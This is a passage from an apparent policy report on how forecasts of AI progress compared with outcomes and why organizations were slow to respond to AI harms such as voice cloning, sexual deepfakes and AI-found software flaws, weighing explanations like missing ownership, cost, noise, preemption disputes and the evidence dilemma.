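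Todd included his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most people's forecasts. They reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He explained that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20, so a benchmark can look stuck shortly before models master it.

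The worst forecasts were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd had given a 7 percent chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027. He wrote that AI seems to have done so in September 2026, about 28 years before the survey's median date, though formally validating the result could take several years.

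Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion by September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. On other measures, progress was 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario, which made it one of the more accurate forecasts.

Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and he had some reason to emphasize fast progress because he had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. But the tournament scores support his main finding. He also found that forecasters hadn't underestimated everything, since most of them, including him, had correctly expected little effect on economic growth and employment so far.

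### How an error in pace becomes an error in date

Institutions usually need a forecast to give a date, and a modest error about the rate of progress can move that date a long way. METR's measurements of *time horizon* show how this happens. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50 percent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had models attempt the same tasks. Models fail more often as tasks get longer, so METR fitted a curve to each model's results to find its time horizon.

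In March 2025 the best model's time horizon was about one hour, and METR estimated that the figure had been doubling every seven months. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours. The time needed to get from one horizon to another is the number of doublings multiplied by the time each doubling takes:

months = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ start)

A rise from 1 to 27 hours is about 4.75 doublings. At the earlier rate of seven months per doubling, it should have taken 33 months, until December 2027. It took about 20 months, or 4.2 months per doubling. An institution that had used the earlier rate to plan for such models would be ready 13 months late, which is longer than Congress took to pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act after its introduction.

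The error grows with the distance of the target. The last row of the table assumes that the pace since March 2025 continues.

| Target, starting from one hour | Months at 7 per doubling | Months at 4.2 per doubling | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours (a working day) | 21 | 13 | 8 |
| 27 hours | 33 | 20 | 13 |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 52 | 31 | 21 |

This calculation is only illustrative, because the figures of 1 hour and 27 hours come from different sets of tasks. METR's early 2026 update added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, according to *METR Time Horizons*. The November update added still longer and more open-ended tasks, Newsroom America reported.

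The time horizons are also less certain than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. At 4.2 months per doubling, that would shift the date at which the trend reaches any given length by about five months. A planner could therefore trust the growth rate more than the forecast dates.

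A tenfold increase in task length is also harder for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as difficult for AI as tasks taking 30, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Models could therefore advance from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The older estimate of a seven-month doubling time covered the easier range, and the faster growth since March 2025 came after models had passed it, which makes the acceleration more impressive.

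A planner who kept checking the trend could have avoided most of the error. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, compared with about 210 days historically. At 135 days, the rise to 27 hours takes 21 months, within about a month of what happened. But the rate may have changed again. Kinniment and colleagues put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a METR estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

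Some critics think METR's chart measures the wrong thing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's work with AI. He calculated that, at an 80 percent success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful, because he inferred the METR figures from a general index of AI capability and some of the real tasks may have been impossible, but the difference is still too large to ignore. An employer estimating when AI will do a job should rely on data from real work, while a security team should care more about the test results, because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

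### The case that experts were roughly right

Alexander judged the 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers more favorably. He graded its 32 milestones in 2023 and found that the researchers had been too early on six and too late on six. Only one outcome fell outside their 90 percent confidence range. He judged them exactly right in expecting AI to write a decent high school history essay in 2023, and a school that had planned around that date would have been nearly ready for ChatGPT.

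Forecasting has a good record in other fields too. A study of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms found that events happened about as often as forecast across 12 subject areas, though forecasts in some highly consequential areas were biased (EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026)).

The two sides measured different things. Alexander counted how often the researchers were early or late on a mixture of tasks, including games and physical ones. The tournament and Todd mostly covered difficult tests of language, mathematics and code in later years. AI took longer than the 2016 survey predicted to beat people at Angry Birds and fold laundry, but less time to transcribe speech, write simple programs and answer open-ended questions. These errors offset each other in a count, but slow progress on laundry did not help a school or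 a software company prepare for AI that could answer questions and write programs sooner than expected.

The researchers may also have been lucky. Alexander found that when Katja Grace repeated the survey in 2022, nine milestones came earlier than the new panel expected and none came later. ChatGPT met five of them within about three months, though the panel had expected them to take four to ten years. He suspects that many respondents gave whatever interval sounded reasonable for a hard problem. A guess of "about six years" was close for language tasks in 2016 but too long in 2022. The new panel's forecast for the history essay was later, at 2025, so a school that used it would have been less prepared than one that used the old forecast.

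The 2016 survey also looks less accurate now than it did in 2023. Its median date for AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066, but according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. Ajeya Cotra had argued on the blog Planned Obsolescence that progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. On the evidence since then, she was right about the abilities most relevant to the harms in this history. The 2016 panel's record looked balanced partly because of when Alexander graded it.

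Changes in wording can also move a forecast by decades, so ministers could have cited the same researchers to justify either acting or waiting. In 2016, researchers gave a median date of 2061 when asked about machines that outperform people at every *task*, and 2138 when asked about every *occupation*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the corresponding dates in the 2023 survey were 2047 and 2116.

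### Capability, harm and response

A forecast can cover *capability* (what a model will be able to do), *harm* (the resulting damage, such as money lost to cloned voices), or *response* (what institutions will do and when, such as the date a rule takes effect). Institutions mostly need forecasts of harm and response, but far fewer of these are on the public record.

The AI Digest survey illustrates the imbalance. Of its eleven questions, five were about benchmarks, four about a company's ratings of how dangerous its models could be, one about revenue and one about public opinion. None was about how many people AI would hurt or what any government would do. In the tournament's scoring, all four AI results were test scores.

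Many forecasts of harm are about human extinction or the distant future, so nobody can score them in time to be useful. For the nearer term, the British NCSC gave probabilities for AI-assisted hacking, but several of its judgements were too vague to score. The security association FIRST published a checkable forecast of the number of software flaws in 2026, and it was far too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* asked about the share of inexperienced people among new hires at 15 large technology companies, and the median expert expected it to stay near its present low level. That question is closer to what a college or labor ministry needs, but most of the answers are for 2030 and 2040.

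Forecasts of how institutions would respond are even rarer. No survey seems to have asked in 2020 when a US rule on voice cloning would take effect, or in 2025 how many months hospitals would need to install twice as many patches.

Better forecasts of capability alone can't give institutions a usable estimate of their risk. Suppose a bank wants to estimate the chance of a large fraud with a cloned voice next year. It needs the probability that clones will be good enough, that criminals will then target the bank, and that its checks will then fail. If experts put the first at 90 percent, but the other two could each be anywhere from 10 to 50 percent, the chance of fraud is between 0.9 and 22.5 percent. Raising the first figure to 100 percent would only change that range to between 1 and 25 percent. Similarly, Sam Altman's forecast about AI's ability to persuade came true, but the feared effect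 on elections mostly did not.

Harm is also harder to forecast because it depends on the response, and an effective precaution makes the forecast look too high. A useful forecast would give separate figures for the harm with and without the precaution. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point in their RAND report, which language models mostly drafted under human direction. They think officials have underused forecasts partly because a probability alone doesn't tell them what their own choices would change.

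AI may soon make ordinary forecasts cheap. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialized AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions, and that a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks to answer them. But he lists questions of the form "if we do this, what happens?" as an unsolved challenge, and those are the questions agencies most need answered.

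### Planning without a reliable date

Sarma and colleagues advise officials to prepare for several possible futures and to decide in advance which observations would make them change course. One trigger they suggest is AI that can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. Anthropic's safety policy similarly tied stronger protections to what a model could do rather than to a particular year.

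A capability trigger only partly corrects for a wrong estimate of pace. Suppose an agency had decided in March 2025 to begin a year of preparations once models reached an eight-hour horizon, hoping to finish before they reached 27 hours. If the horizon doubled every seven months, the agency would have had just over 12 months. If it doubled every 4.2 months, the agency would have had about seven months and finished nearly five months late. To finish in time at the faster pace, it would have needed to start when the horizon was about four hours, when the need would have been harder to prove.

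## Which organizational factors explain the gap

Researchers who study disasters, intelligence failures and bureaucracies have proposed at least eight reasons why organizations do not act on warnings. A factor that explains the gap well should be present in the seven AI cases and either absent or overcome in the three successes: the year 2000 date repairs, quantum-resistant encryption and AI companies' biological protections. The first table gives each AI case's dates, with lead and lag in months. The second lists the organizations that could have acted and the means available to them.

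| Case | Warning | Demonstration | Harm | Binding response | Lead | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voices | Apr 2017 | Nov 2016 | Mar 2019 | Feb 2024 (US) | 23 | 59 |
| Sexual deepfakes | Dec 2017 | Nov 2017 | Nov 2017 | May 2025 (US) | −1 | 90 |
| Student essays | Jan 2020 | Jan 2020 | Oct 2022 | Mar 2026 (New York City) | 33 | 41 |
| Removed safeguards | Aug 2023 | Oct 2023 | None traced | Aug 2025 (EU) | – | – |
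| Persuasion | Feb 2018 | May 2021 | None shown | Feb 2025 (EU) | – | – |
| AI that writes software | Jul 2021 | Jun 2021 | Nov 2022, cause disputed | Mar 2025 (New York State) | 16 | 28 |
| AI that finds flaws | Feb 2018 | Aug 2016 | Feb 2026 | Jun 2026 (US) | 96 | 4 |

| Case | Who could have acted | Legal power | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voices | FTC, FCC, banks, telephone and cloning companies | FCC: yes, under a 1991 law. FTC: could make rules, but lost its main route to refunds in 2021 | Enough for an FCC ruling in 12 weeks |
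| Sexual deepfakes | Congress, states, websites | Congress and states: yes | Not the obstacle |
| Student essays | Schools, districts, universities | Yes | Short of time and training |
| Removed safeguards | Developers, NTIA, European Commission | Developers: until release. NTIA: advice only. Commission: yes, with fines since August 2026 | 36 people in the EU's evaluation unit |
| Persuasion | Congress, states, AI companies | Yes, each within its own field | Not the obstacle for Congress |
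| AI that writes software | Statistical agencies, universities, employers | Over data and courses, but not over hiring | Surveys too small to find the problem |
| AI that finds flaws | NIST, CISA, software makers, volunteers, all users | CISA: over federal agencies only | Short at NIST, at CISA and among volunteers |

In all five cases with a documented harm, someone had publicly shown that the technique worked, either before the harm or in the same month. In four of them, there was also more than a year's warning, so lack of notice is a poor general explanation for the gap. In most cases, somebody also had the legal power to do more.

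Some of the difference in lag between organizations also comes from when each harm began. The harms began between November 2017 and February 2026, but all seven responses took effect within 28 months of each other, so the later a harm began, the shorter its lag. The most likely common cause of the responses is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which made AI a political priority. If lag is measured from that release instead, Congress took 30 months to pass a law on sexual deepfakes and New York's schools took 40 to issue guidance, which reverses their order in the table.

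### Problems without an owner

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote, in a passage reprinted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), that surprise includes the dangers "everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of". Each organization knows about the threat but thinks another is more responsible for dealing with it, so it returns to the work its superiors will judge.

In 2010, American intelligence agencies started a prediction market on their classified network, where staff traded points on future events. For example, if an option paid one point if North Korea tested a nuclear weapon by a certain date, a price of 0.6 implied about a 60 percent chance of a test. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that the market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, but no office would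 take charge of getting them into intelligence reports. One official said that when everyone is responsible for something, no one is. The National Intelligence Council accepted the job, then handed it back to the research agency that had helped launch the market. That agency's leaders decided that running a finished system was outside their mandate, and funding ended in 2020.

Cloned voices fit this explanation well, because two regulators and three industries could each have handled part of the problem. The job losses fit even better, because no public body is responsible for a 22-year-old's chance of getting a first programming job. But every school was responsible for its own coursework and NIST for its own database, and both were still late. All three successes had a responsible institution, so having one may be necessary, but it isn't enough.

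### Costs now, benefits later

Leaders have to fund preparation now, but if it works, a disaster doesn't happen, and they may have left by the time it would have. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) examined whether American voters reward preparation, using results from more than 3,000 counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they compared the vote for the president's party with federal spending over the previous three years on disaster relief and on preparedness, such as flood control. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national conditions in each election.

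Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in vote share for the president's party, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Federal spending was consistent with those incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year for relief and $195 million for preparedness, a ratio of about 16 to 1.

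Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1 percent rise in preparedness spending cut damage in the next four-year election cycle by about 0.105 percent. That meant spending $6.7 million to avoid $49.4 million in damage, or $7.37 saved per dollar. They estimated a total saving of about $15 per dollar over the whole life of the investment, but given their standard error, the total could be anywhere from about $3 to $27. An additional dollar would save less than the average if officials had already funded the most urgent projects.

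Voters apparently responded more to who received the money than to when the benefit came. They rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, not relief for shared needs such as clearing debris. They ignored preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term, so shortsightedness probably doesn't explain why preparedness earned no votes, despite the paper's title. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of a 2022 study, reports that voters are more interested in preparedness than legislators typically think, though interest in a program doesn't necessarily lead people to vote for the politician who funds it.

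Cost helps to explain why NIST's database and the volunteers who maintain software were underfunded, and why cloning companies left out consent checks. It explains little about sexual deepfakes or robocalls, because the government can pass a criminal statute or issue a ruling for almost nothing. Organizations completed the Y2K date repairs even though they cost the United States about $100 billion. Auditors had threatened to withhold approval of the current accounts, so managers faced immediate consequences if they didn't prepare.

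### Noise and false alarms

Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* attributes the surprise of December 1941 to confusing evidence beforehand. Several agencies each held part of the evidence, and other signals pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Bureaucracy and secrecy slowed or stopped some of the useful signals. Earlier signs of an attack had also worked like false alarms and made America less vigilant, according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*.

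Richard Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, put more of the blame on leaders, who "often hear but dismiss correct estimates". In one of his examples, the Israeli command thought an Arab attack more likely in May 1973 than in October. General Elazar, the chief of staff, lost credibility with his colleagues after a false alarm in May, so he could not persuade them in October, when he was right. Betts concluded that such failures are inevitable. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, described the resulting paradox that major failures happen even though accurate signals always exist beforehand.

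Noise could explain why schools were unprepared, since their leaders were dealing with the pandemic for much of the time between the first warning about AI-written essays and the release of ChatGPT. It doesn't explain the response to cloned voices, since the FTC invited the experts to speak, or to sexual deepfakes, which journalists covered almost from the start. Betts's account fits both of these cases better, because officials heard the warnings and did little.

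The forecast of Y2K failures in chips embedded in machinery was far too high, but the error didn't stop the repairs. Nobody knew about it until the last months of 1999, when most of the work was finished. AI persuasion may be a better test of whether false alarms weaken the response to later warnings. Officials who heard that deepfakes would overwhelm the 2024 elections, and then saw little happen, have a reason to discount the next warning, but nobody has measured whether they do.

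### Forecasts that reach no decision

Officials find a forecast useful only if it bears on a choice they are about to make. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the intelligence market or a related forecasting project, and asked how such projects could become permanent. Fifteen described bureaucratic obstacles, 14 mentioned decision-makers' lack of interest, and 12 said people did not know how accurate the forecasts were. Only two thought the tools were hard to use. One official estimated that analysts cited the market in 10 to 20 finished reports in total.

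One interviewee said that most high-stakes choices don't depend on whether the chance of an event is 20 or 40 percent. Another thought the designers had made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". These are opinions about causes, from people the researchers mostly knew through forecasting work. The market's accuracy is also in dispute. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019) points out that the market's users had volunteered, so they may have been better forecasters than their colleagues. If so, ignoring the market was less of a mistake than it seems.

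This explanation covers few of the seven cases, because most of the warnings contained no date or probability to ignore. It best fits the flaw-finding case, where Britain's NCSC published probabilities, but a hospital couldn't tell from them how many more patches to expect. In the successful cases, people had connected the forecast to a decision in advance, as with the AI companies' capability thresholds and Mosca's inequality for replacing encryption.

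### The evidence dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many businesses and habits depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. In their 2025 safety report, Bengio and colleagues described an *evidence dilemma* for AI, in which acting early means relying on weak evidence, but waiting for strong evidence may mean acting too late. Collingridge was mainly concerned with technologies becoming harder to control, but the evidence dilemma can arise even when a technology stays easy to control, because it may cause harm before there is strong evidence of the risk.

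Military planners also have to choose whether to act before they are certain. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) argues from Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Arab-Israeli war that the idea of an unmistakable warning gives policymakers a false sense of security. Schelling had observed earlier that people fail to act "until they are sure it is the occasion–which is usually too late".

Open-weight models are the clearest AI example of this dilemma. NTIA chose to collect evidence, but nobody can recall a released model if the evidence shows it is dangerous. The dilemma also excuses some of the inaction on persuasion. But it applies only while the evidence is weak, and most of the delay on cloned voices, deepfakes and AI-written essays came after the harm was documented. American regulators knew of a €220,000 voice fraud for more than four years before they had a rule. The builders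 of the new encryption and of the biological protections faced a real evidence dilemma and acted anyway, because they thought waiting was the worse mistake.

A scandal often ends the dilemma by supplying the missing evidence and making the problem urgent. In 1988 the Morris worm, a graduate student's self-copying program, halted about a tenth of the early internet within a day, and the first Computer Emergency Response Team followed. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies, even though scientists broadly agreed that nobody should try this yet. China made it a crime only afterward. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) classes the worm as a failure to detect a danger and the gene editing as a failure to act on one. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that global AI rules may also advance quickly only after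 a crisis.

American rules on cloned voices and deepfakes also came after scandals. The FCC acted less than three weeks after a fake President Biden called voters, and Congress acted after the family of a 14-year-old deepfake victim reached a senator. The 2019 voice fraud and the first Reddit deepfake videos were scandals too, but neither led to a federal rule. Their victims were a company and a group of actresses, many of them foreign, so the victims' political influence probably mattered as much as the harm.

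Rules written after a scandal tend to address the specifics of that scandal. For example, the FCC's ruling covers telephone calls but not the voice messages that someone later sent in Marco Rubio's name. But regulators don't always need a scandal to act. The EU adopted its rules on manipulation and on general-purpose models without one.

### Missing powers and staff

An agency can recognize a threat and want to act but lack the authority or staff to do so. NTIA could only advise. The European Commission had duties to enforce from August 2025 but could not issue fines for another year. CISA had lost about a third of its staff before the surge in software flaws. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, argues that governments need much deeper technical expertise throughout their institutions.

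Some institutions already had the power they needed and could have acted earlier. The FCC is the best example. Its power over cloned voices in robocalls came from a 1991 law, so it could have issued its ruling years earlier. Congress could have passed a deepfake law in 2018, and any school could have had students write essays in class. Staffing matters more in explaining the backlog in NIST's database.

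The successes are consistent with money and staff making a difference, but they don't separate that effect from other factors. Congress gave agencies emergency money for the date repairs only after auditors and committees had made the problem a priority. Money and staff may be a result of the decision to act as often as a cause of it.

### Organized opposition and the fight over state laws

Companies that would have to obey a rule can lobby against it or sue. The largest such dispute in the United States is over *preemption*, in which federal law overrides state laws. Supporters want one national standard so that companies don't have to follow different rules in each state. Opponents fear losing state protections before Congress replaces them.

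In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republican lawmakers tried again to preempt state AI laws that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). On December 11 President Trump signed an executive order against those laws. California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

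Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the order created a Justice Department task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to override state law.

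Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have tried to write a compromise. Their June draft proposed overriding state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It would leave in place general laws, rules for companies and people who use AI, and protections for minors. On November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws stricter than the federal one would survive. As of early December 2026, no preemption statute had passed, and the question will go to a House with a Democratic majority in January.

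Opposition can weaken a law without winning in court. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it and before any judge had ruled. Broadband Breakfast quotes EPIC saying the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

But this dispute can't explain most of the gap, because five of the seven binding responses were in force before the December 2025 order. The House passed the deepfake law by 409 to 2, and no industry campaigned against rules for homework. The dispute is a greater danger to future responses. Virginia had a deepfake law almost six years before Congress did, and New York was the first to ask employers whether automation had caused layoffs. If Congress blocks such laws and passes nothing equivalent, the next lag could be longer. Based on its wording, the FRONTIER Act would probably affect California's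 law on AI companies' safety frameworks more than Virginia's law on deepfakes.

### Benefits spread too widely

If an AI company pays for a shared emergency plan, its competitors and the public get most of the benefit. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies therefore spend too little on such plans, even if they spend heavily on preventing failures in their own models. Companies also gain customers by moving quickly, and public commitments limit what their managers can do later. Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a climate disaster. When players didn't know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even though the players understood the danger and preferred to cooperate.

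Open-source software maintained by volunteers best fits the explanation that protection is neglected when most of the benefit goes to others. Thousands of companies benefit from each repair, but no single company has much reason to pay for it. Similarly, a voice-cloning company that checks for consent may lose a sale to protect a stranger from fraud. The voters Healy and Malhotra studied, who rewarded payments to individuals and ignored shared protection, may be another example.

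The explanation also fits the date repairs, where institutions did prepare, since each bank that repaired its software mainly protected itself. For encryption, the government paid for standards that everyone could use. The biological protections are an exception, because Anthropic and OpenAI paid for measures that largely benefited other people. Avoiding blame for an attack may have been reason enough while the cost was modest. The explanation does not account for schools' lack of preparation, since a teacher who changes an assignment gets much of the benefit.

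### When waiting is the better choice

All eight explanations assume, often wrongly, that the organizations should have acted sooner. Most warnings don't come true, and an early rule may target the wrong thing. The Centre for Future Generations, which wants faster regulation, concedes that the EU's AI Act may be premature and may lock institutions into a path that doesn't match how AI develops. Colorado replaced its AI law after two years, and New York dropped its ban on ChatGPT after less than five months.

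Delaying a precaution for a year saves money if the organization learns in that time that the precaution is useless, but loses money if the harm comes first. As an invented example, suppose a precaution costs $10 million and there is a 60 percent chance that another year of evidence would show it to be useless. Waiting saves $6 million on average. If there is also a 5 percent chance that the precaution would prevent a $50 million loss during that year, the expected cost of waiting is $2.5 million, so waiting is still the better choice. If the possible loss is $500 million, the expected cost rises to $25 million and the organization should act now.

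A good record of ignoring warnings therefore proves little. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950 and denied every year that war was coming. The researcher said, "I was only wrong twice." He was right about 96 percent of the time but wrong about both world wars.

Waiting was reasonable for persuasion, at least for new laws, because the first fears were about deepfakes and the stronger evidence now concerns conversation. It was also reasonable to wait before blocking particular products, buying AI detectors and designing retraining programs. The case for waiting is much weaker for NIST's database and the volunteer maintainers, who needed help whether or not AI improved. It is also much weaker for cloned voices and sexual deepfakes once people had been hurt. For open weights, it holds only until release. Even where waiting is right, the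 extra year produces no evidence unless someone keeps measuring.

### Ten cases and eight causes

Ten cases are too few to separate the effects of eight factors. If each factor is either present or absent, there are 2^8, or 256, possible combinations, and ten cases can cover at most ten of them, so many different explanations would fit equally well. The factors also tend to occur together. An agency seldom gets staff for work that isn't clearly its duty, and nobody has a reason to become the owner when the benefits are widely spread. All ten cases are on the list because their results were already known or seemed to be, which makes it easy to find a factor that matches.

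Comparing similar organizations that received the same warning would give better evidence. The closest pair here is Britain's exam boards and New York's schools. After ChatGPT's release, the boards took five months to produce a rule on coursework, while New York took 41 months to produce its rule. The boards already required work to be the pupil's own, which suggests an existing rule saves a lot of time. But the two also differ in size, country and purpose, so even this comparison is only suggestive.

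### Remedies and the evidence for them

Betts doubted that reorganizing would help much. He thought most popular remedies were impractical, because leaders have little time, or would create new problems. For instance, planning for the worst case would produce more false alarms. The evidence for the remedies now proposed for AI is thin, but some have been tested.

Some evidence supports giving preparation a *named owner*. Federal Year 2000 computer repairs sped up after President Clinton made each agency head responsible, though hearings, grades and extra money came in the same period. Many of the officials whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed wanted a senior "champion", preferably one with a budget. Sixty percent also favored requiring analysts to mention the prediction market's forecasts and explain any disagreement. Others feared that this would "incentivize checking a box". The agencies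 closed the market without finding out whether the requirement would work.

*Agreed triggers* led Anthropic and OpenAI to add biological protections in 2025 without proof of danger. This is evidence that triggers can cause action, but both companies had written their own and could change them. Mengesha adds that such triggers are internal to each company and cover one kind of danger at a time. No company's policy specifies a response to, for example, a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems.

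Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan stating what event would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans for gaps, and participants might post a bond they would lose if they failed to act. He acknowledges that organizations could file plans they had no ability or intention to carry out, and that regulated companies might influence the choice of scenarios. Nobody has tried the registry, so the case for it rests on analogies with nuclear safety and public health.

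The same proposal includes exercises, which have had mixed results. In July 2004, federal and Louisiana officials rehearsed their response to Hurricane Pam, an imaginary storm that flooded New Orleans. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded the city, and the response still failed. An exercise can expose a gap, but closing it before a disaster still requires funding.

*Outside pressure* has the most encouraging record of these remedies, though that record consists mainly of one success. In the 1990s, auditors got companies to fix the Year 2000 date fault by making approval of their accounts depend on the repairs, without having to convince finance directors that the fault would be a catastrophe. Insurers could similarly reduce fraud that uses cloned voices by refusing to cover any large transfer that staff had not confirmed by calling back on a known number.
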